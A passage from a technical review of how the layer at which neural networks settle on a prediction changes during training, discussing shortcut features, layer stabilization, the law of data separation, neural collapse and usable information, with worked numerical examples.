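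Both features needed the same amount of computation, so the difference in strength must have produced the preference. A nearest-neighbor probe would probably still rank the stronger feature as shallower, because that feature would dominate the distances between inputs. In the paired images, the network may likewise rely on a white patch or a bright digit because it stands out, and the patch or digit may have a low depth for the same reason. Hermann and colleagues also found that a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger of two colored shapes, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

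All the comparisons between data with and without a shortcut use depth at the end of training. Murali and colleagues saw peaks at early layers after two epochs, but they don't show plots for the same data without shortcuts. A network trained without shortcuts might also resolve many images in early layers after two epochs and then resolve them in deeper layers as training continues, or it might resolve them in deeper layers from the start. Plotting both networks at the same epochs would show which happens.

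### Fine-tuning on blurred and noisy images

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares ViT-B/16 with separate copies fine-tuned on 10,000 photographs with added blur or random noise. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, these are ordinary distortions that were not designed to fool the network.

Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9 to 75.3 percent, but made little or no difference to accuracy on noisy or undistorted photographs. Fine-tuning on noise likewise helped mainly with noisy photographs.

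Gao and colleagues used a logit lens, which applied the final classifier to the classification token after each layer, and recorded the first layer at which the correct class had the highest score. On distorted photographs, this layer was earlier, on average, in the fine-tuned networks than in the original, and the difference was larger for blur than for noise. All the networks gave the correct class about the same probability in the early layers, but those fine-tuned on the strongest distortions tended to give it a higher probability in the middle to late layers.

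The first layer at which the correct class leads isn't necessarily the layer at which the prediction settles. After fine-tuning, the correct class for a photograph could take the lead two layers earlier than before, lose it, and regain it only near the top, so that the prediction settles later than it did before fine-tuning.

The averages also leave out photographs for which the correct class did not come first at any layer. If each network's average covers its own set of photographs, the fine-tuned networks' averages probably include some difficult photographs that the original network never recognized. For these, the correct class would tend to come first only at late layers. Including them would raise the fine-tuned networks' averages, which would hide part of the change rather than create it.

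Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to measuring how depth changes during training, because it applies the same kind of readout to one network at two points. It doesn't measure what happens between those points, and because it compares the readouts with the true class, it mixes photographs the network already classified correctly with ones it learned during fine-tuning. Recording the last layer at which the answer changes, only for photographs that both versions classify correctly, would show whether fine-tuning made the network settle on its existing answers at an earlier layer.

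## Explanations for a settling layer that moves during training

Four accounts of how layers develop can be used to predict the depth at which examples settle. Most of the researchers who proposed them were trying to explain something else, so the predictions in this table are inferences from their work.

| Explanation | Settling layer of an example the network has already learned | Average over the examples learned so far |
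|---|---|---|
| Lower layers stabilize before upper ones | can't drop into layers that have stopped changing | moves deeper |
| Each layer shrinks class overlap by the same factor, and the factor falls | moves shallower | could go either way, since harder examples keep joining |
| Class clusters keep tightening in the middle layers | moves shallower, if it moves | the same |
| Easy features carry more usable information | stays put unless the network switches features | moves deeper |

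### Lower layers that stabilize first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer of a network during training with the same layer at the end. They recorded how a layer's neurons responded to a set of images at both times and kept the directions that explained 99 percent of the variation. Then they found the linear transformations that best aligned the two sets of directions and averaged the resulting correlations. In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the layers nearest the input generally reached their final form first, though the very top layers were an exception.

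They also tested this order with "freeze training", which stops updating the convolutional network's layers one after another from the bottom. In a ten-layer network, for example, layer 3 would stop changing after 30 percent of training. The networks generalized slightly better, if anything, so the later changes to their lower layers seem to have been unnecessary.

Language models show a similar order. *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) measured how closely the vectors each layer adds resemble those at the last checkpoint in five Pythia models. Earlier layers approached their final state sooner in models of every size, and larger models also approached it faster. A fifth of the way through training, the average similarity in Pythia 2.8B was 0.8 for the feed-forward parts and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest models. *Inference-Time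 Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) used another measure on Pythia models with up to 410 million weights. By that measure, only the first two layers became constant before training ended, and they did so in the last third.

This order limits how far a settling layer can move toward the input, as the stable lower layers do in the Pythia checkpoints. The settling layer for the garden bird couldn't have dropped from layer 6 to layer 3 if the first three layers had stopped changing by step 10,000.

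The order does explain why examples that need the upper layers get a lasting answer late. As these examples are learned, they raise the average settling layer over learned images, even if the images learned earlier still settle where they did before. This explanation fits the chest X-rays. It fits less well with the vision transformers whose early layers lost accuracy late in training, because those layers were evidently still changing.

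The settling layer can also move without a change in the similarity score, because linear transformations don't affect the score but can affect nearest-neighbor probes. For example, stretching a layer's hidden states in one direction can leave the score at 1 but change an example's nearest neighbors.

Researchers disagree about why layers settle in this order. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes it to flatter minima in the shallower layers, which make their gradients steadier. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that gradients in the shallower layers may vanish as the loss gets small. Those layers would then stop changing whether or not they had reached a good state.

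Some results also suggest that differences between layers fade. *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* (Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand, 2024) proves that in a model of networks with normalization layers, the layers' effective learning rates become equal under any constant learning rate. *Layer Dynamics of Linearised Neural Nets* (2019) found that in a small digit classifier, the size of the weights grew at different speeds in different layers at first, but at similar speeds in the upper layers later. Neither result directly contradicts Raghu and colleagues, since two layers can change at the same speed while one is much closer to its final state.

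### A constant ratio from layer to layer

Before their work on language models, He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a regular pattern in image classifiers. They measured how much the classes overlap at a layer by

D = Tr(SS_w · SS_b⁺),

where SS_w is a matrix describing the spread of hidden states within classes, SS_b describes the spread of the class averages, the plus sign marks a generalized inverse and Tr adds up the diagonal. In trained networks, the overlap after layer l was approximately

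D_l ≈ ρˡ · D₀,

where D₀ is the overlap in the raw images and ρ is a factor below 1. For a 20-layer network trained on Fashion MNIST, ρ was 0.818, which halves the overlap about every three and a half layers.

The number of layers needed to bring the overlap down to 1 percent of its initial value is

l = ln(0.01) / ln(ρ), rounded up.

That gives 21 layers if ρ is 0.8 and 7 layers if ρ is 0.5. At this network's ρ of 0.818 it gives 23, which is more layers than the network has, so about 2 percent of the overlap is left at the last layer. If ρ falls during training, the overlap reaches a fixed threshold at a layer closer to the input.

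Applying this to single examples requires assuming that each image settles once the overlap drops below its own threshold. An easy image might settle when the overlap falls to 30 percent, and a hard one only when it falls to 2 percent.

| Factor ρ | Easy image settles at | Hard image settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | layer 6 | layer 18 |
| 0.5 | layer 2 | layer 6 |

Both images move to about a third of their earlier depth. The hard one moves 12 layers and the easy one 4, but their order stays the same, so a rank correlation with learning order would not show the change.

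This explanation depends mostly on the assumption that each image's level stays fixed. If an image settles when the network has completed half of its total change in log D, the depth at which it settles doesn't depend on ρ, just as with the even layer contributions in language models. A constant ratio therefore predicts a falling settling layer only if the standard for settling doesn't rise with the network's performance.

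The law also describes only the last part of training. In an untrained network, the overlap may increase from layer to layer. The lower layers then learn to reduce it faster than the upper ones, which catch up later. In one 20-layer network, the even pattern began to appear at about epoch 100 and continued to become clearer.

As the later layers catch up, they can move a relative threshold deeper. In a hypothetical ten-layer network, layers 1 to 5 each multiply the overlap by 0.7 early in training, and layers 6 to 10 don't change it. By the end of training, all ten layers multiply it by 0.7. The overlap first drops below 20 percent at layer 5 both early and late in training. But the layer that completes half of the total reduction, measured on a log scale, moves from layer 3 to layer 5, even though layers 1 to 5 haven't changed.

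The pattern did not appear without batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's values using the current batch. In residual networks, it held from block to block but not from layer to layer. It did not seem to hold for the language model BERT, and He and Su acknowledge that some networks with good test performance don't show it either.

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, call the law brittle. Using a related measure of overlap, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST while varying the nonlinearity of the units and the amount of noise in training. The upper layers did most of the separating when nonlinearity was strong and noise was low, and the lower layers did when nonlinearity was weak and noise was high. In between, the layers shared the separating evenly, and those networks had the highest test accuracy.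 Noise from wrong labels, a higher learning rate, smaller batches or dropout, which switches off random units during training, had much the same effect.

Their theory compares the network to a chain of blocks joined by springs. The stretch of each spring represents how much one layer separates the classes, friction represents nonlinearity, and random shaking represents noise. At rest, each spring stretches more than the one before it by

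μ_f / k without noise, and about (μ_f − μ_b) / 2k with strong noise,

where k is the stiffness of the springs and μ_f and μ_b are the friction against forward and backward movement. With k = 1, μ_f = 0.1 and μ_b = 0.2, each spring stretches 0.1 more than the last in a quiet chain, and 0.05 less in a strongly shaken one. The sign flips because friction is greater in the backward direction, and only noise ever pushes the blocks backward. Shi and colleagues connect this to the way noise accumulates on its way up through a network.

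In strongly nonlinear networks trained with little noise, the weights of the deep layers moved faster than those of the shallow ones. This is the most serious challenge to a fixed bottom-up order. Many training schedules lower the learning rate over time, which reduces noise. If the pattern across separately trained networks also applied within a single run, learning would shift toward deeper layers after each cut in the learning rate, and settling layers might also move deeper.

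The loss experiment by Baldock and colleagues is only partly consistent with this, because their least noisy training moved the clusters into the last layers with the hinge loss but not with cross-entropy.

### Clusters that keep tightening

A network's hidden states can keep changing after it classifies every training image correctly. In a process called neural collapse, the next-to-last layer's states for each class cluster more tightly around their average, and the class averages move toward equal distances from one another. If states in the middle layers clustered similarly, answers could become readable there that weren't before.

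*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an early phase of training in which the lower layers move first, and a later phase in which the top layers compress their information first and cause the lower layers to follow. This reversal could make settling layers shallower late in training.

Tighter clusters lower an example's depth, however, only if they change which class wins the vote at some layer. In the invented vote from the section on measurement, a slightly tighter bird cluster at layer 2 could have lowered the photograph's depth from 3 to 1. Tighter clusters at layers 3 to 5 would not have changed the depth, because "bird" had already won there.

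Most proofs in this area concern deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear steps between them. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that a measure of class overlap shrinks at least geometrically across the layers. One of its conditions is balancedness, which roughly means that the weights of neighboring layers match in strength. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) gives a similar result for the spread within classes, but states that it covers trained networks, not how they change during training.

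These theorems don't quite explain the law that He and Su observed, because *The Law of Parsimony* measures overlap differently. It divides the total spread within classes by the total spread between them. Suppose two classes differ along one direction, with a spread of 1 between them and 0.1 within them. Each class also has a spread of 1 along a second, irrelevant direction. The ratio of the totals is then 1.1, and a linear layer that shrinks the irrelevant spread to 0.01 lowers it to 0.11. He and Su's D ignores the irrelevant direction, so it stays at 0.1. He and Su note that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged, so nonlinearity must be essential to their law. The ratio is more relevant to nearest-neighbor probes, since irrelevant spread affects which images are neighbors.

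More recent theory shows that adding layers can stop neural collapse from being the best solution. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyzes a model in which the lower part of the network is so flexible that each training image's features can take any value. Linear layers are stacked on top, and training minimizes cross-entropy with no weight penalty. With one linear layer, collapse is the best solution. With three or more linear layers and at least four classes, collapse is still locally optimal, so training can end there, but better solutions exist.

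The better solutions use fewer independent directions, and repeated multiplication weakens them less. For K classes and L layers, the size of the scores under collapse, relative to a solution with r equally strong directions, is

[(K − 1) / r]^(−L/2).

With ten classes, four layers and r = 5, this is (9/5)⁻², or about 0.31, so the simpler solution gets scores about three times as large from weights of the same size. Earlier work attributed such results to weight penalties, but Garrod and colleagues show that depth is enough to produce them. They also find that wide networks with random starting weights tend to move toward collapse early in training, which works in the opposite direction.

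Which solution the network reaches may make little difference to the settling layer. In the limit of very many layers, the best arrangement that Garrod and colleagues identify places the class averages evenly around a circle. With ten classes, the averages would be 36 degrees apart, and each image would still be nearest to its own class average. In both kinds of solution, all the images of a class already coincide at the bottom of the modeled stack, so the theory can't describe clustering that spreads downward from one layer to the next, and that part of the explanation is still a conjecture.

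### Easy features and usable information

Murali and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why images with an easy shortcut settle early. They use a quantity called usable information, which measures how much an input helps a limited family of predictors to guess the label. For one example, it is

log₂ g′(y given x) − log₂ g(y),

where g′ is the probability that the best predictor in the family gives to the correct label y after seeing the input x, and g is the probability it gives without seeing the input. With two equally common classes, g is 0.5. An X-ray that lets the predictor reach 0.9 carries about 0.85 bits of usable information, and one that only gets it to 0.6 carries about 0.26 bits. Ordinary mutual information has no such limit on the predictor, so encrypting the X-rays would leave it unchanged, even though they would become far harder to classify.

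A proposition by Murali and colleagues compares a dataset that contains a misleading feature with one that doesn't. If the dataset with the feature has a lower average prediction depth, then it contains more information that convolutional networks can use. The result assumes networks of limited depth and width, and conditions on prediction depth that the researchers call mild.

As stated, the proposition infers more information from low depth, but an explanation of depth has to infer low depth from more information. Murali and colleagues make this second inference when they say that images with shortcuts need fewer layers because they carry more usable information. Swapping the roles of the two datasets would justify it, apart from ties, but only if the assumptions still hold after the swap. The wider argument also assumes that early layers tend to learn easy features and that networks learn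 easy features first, and both premises are close to what needs explaining.

The proposition compares two datasets, not two checkpoints, so it does not by itself predict whether the settling layer will move during training. Combined with those premises, it predicts that a network will first learn images with easy features, which settle at shallow layers, and later learn images that settle at deeper layers. The settling layer of an image the network has already learned would change only if the network began to classify the image by a different feature. For example, a network that first recognized a collapsed lung from the lung itself and later from the chest drain might settle on the same answer at a shallower layer.

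A network can also learn some patterns before others even when they all need the same number of layers. Hacohen and Weinshall (2023), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, show that wide deep linear networks learn exponentially faster along the directions in which the data vary most. A single linear layer can compute anything a deep linear network can, so the patterns learned late need no more layers than those learned early. Hacohen and Weinshall also find signs of the same bias in nonlinear networks.

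### A preference for few layers, or a by-product

Each of these accounts can explain early settling without any preference for using few layers. The usual loss depends only on the output, and a standard network runs every layer anyway. The speed-prior reading holds only if training also favors a solution that finishes early over an equally accurate one that finishes late.

The minimal-depth hypothesis of Galanti and colleagues is the best support for this explanation. They propose that each dataset has some number L₀ such that, in any network with at least L₀ layers, every layer from L₀ onward comes to separate the classes by their centers. The hypothesis covers fully connected and convolutional networks whose layers are all the same size, trained with cross-entropy, SGD and weight decay. In their experiments, effective depth did level off as they added layers.

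If a network spread its work evenly across its layers, one would expect L₀ to increase with depth. Suppose an 8-layer and a 20-layer network both follow He and Su's law, and both have reduced the overlap to 1 percent by the next-to-last layer. Each layer then multiplies the overlap by about 0.52 in the first network and 0.78 in the second, so the overlap falls to 10 percent at layer 4 in the first but only at layer 10 in the second. With a constant L₀, this layer would be the same in both. An optimizer that resolves the examples in the first few layers when 20 are available does seem biased toward shallow solutions.

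But a network could also resolve examples in its lower layers because those layers are good enough to separate the classes. Training adjusts all the layers at once, and the lower layers of a deep network may learn much the same features as a shallow network would. The layers above then only have to keep the classes separate. Larger margins also keep reducing the cross-entropy loss, and clearer separation in the lower layers is one way to get them. If so, L₀ would reflect how many layers the task needs under ordinary training.

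Weight decay probably doesn't discourage Galanti and colleagues' networks from using more layers, although it is the only part of their objective that could discourage computation, by penalizing large weights. It applies equally at every layer, so it doesn't favor computing in the lower layers over the upper ones. The networks also use batch normalization, which lets a layer's weights shrink with almost no effect on what the layer computes.

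Galanti and colleagues say that the effective depth SGD finds need not be the lowest possible. Their hypothesis also describes trained networks, so a constant L₀ would be compatible with settling layers that fell, rose or stayed the same during training.

The results of Shi and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a general tendency to use few layers. They shifted the reduction in overlap from lower layers to upper ones by changing settings such as the batch size and the dropout rate, which do not penalize depth. He and Su's analysis even gives a reason to spread the reduction across layers. They prove that, if small changes are equally large at every layer, the total reduction is least sensitive to them when every layer contributes the same factor. If two layers together reduce the overlap to a quarter, a small change ε in both factors alters the result by about ε when each factor is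 0.5, but by about 1.25ε when one factor is 0.25 and the other is 1.

Classes can become more separate with depth even when a network learns without labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) examined deep belief networks trained one layer at a time on MNIST images, and found that the digit classes became steadily more separate over tens of layers. Classes are therefore readable in middle layers partly as a side effect of learning the structure of the images.

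Language models after pretraining provide a different kind of counterexample. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that released instruction-tuned models stay farther from their own final predictions until later in the stack. The difference remained when the researchers matched the models' endpoints and when they compared the models on the same preceding text. When they swapped parts between models, the late feed-forward layers had the largest effect of the layer groups tested. Instruction tuning may require new computation in those layers, which could outweigh a weak tendency toward early settling. Any such tendency is evidently too weak to make further training shift predictions toward the input in general.

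Even a real preference for early class separation would not amount to the speed prior that interests safety researchers, because early settling doesn't limit later computation. A network can settle on "bird" at layer 8 and use layers 9 to 16 to compute something else, as long as "bird" stays readable.

An experiment could separate the two readings by using one feature that takes two layers to compute and another that takes six, adjusted so that networks trained on either feature alone learn it equally fast and with equal margins. Networks would then be trained on data where both features predict the label. If they still relied on the two-layer feature across many random starts, ease of learning and margin growth could not readily explain why.
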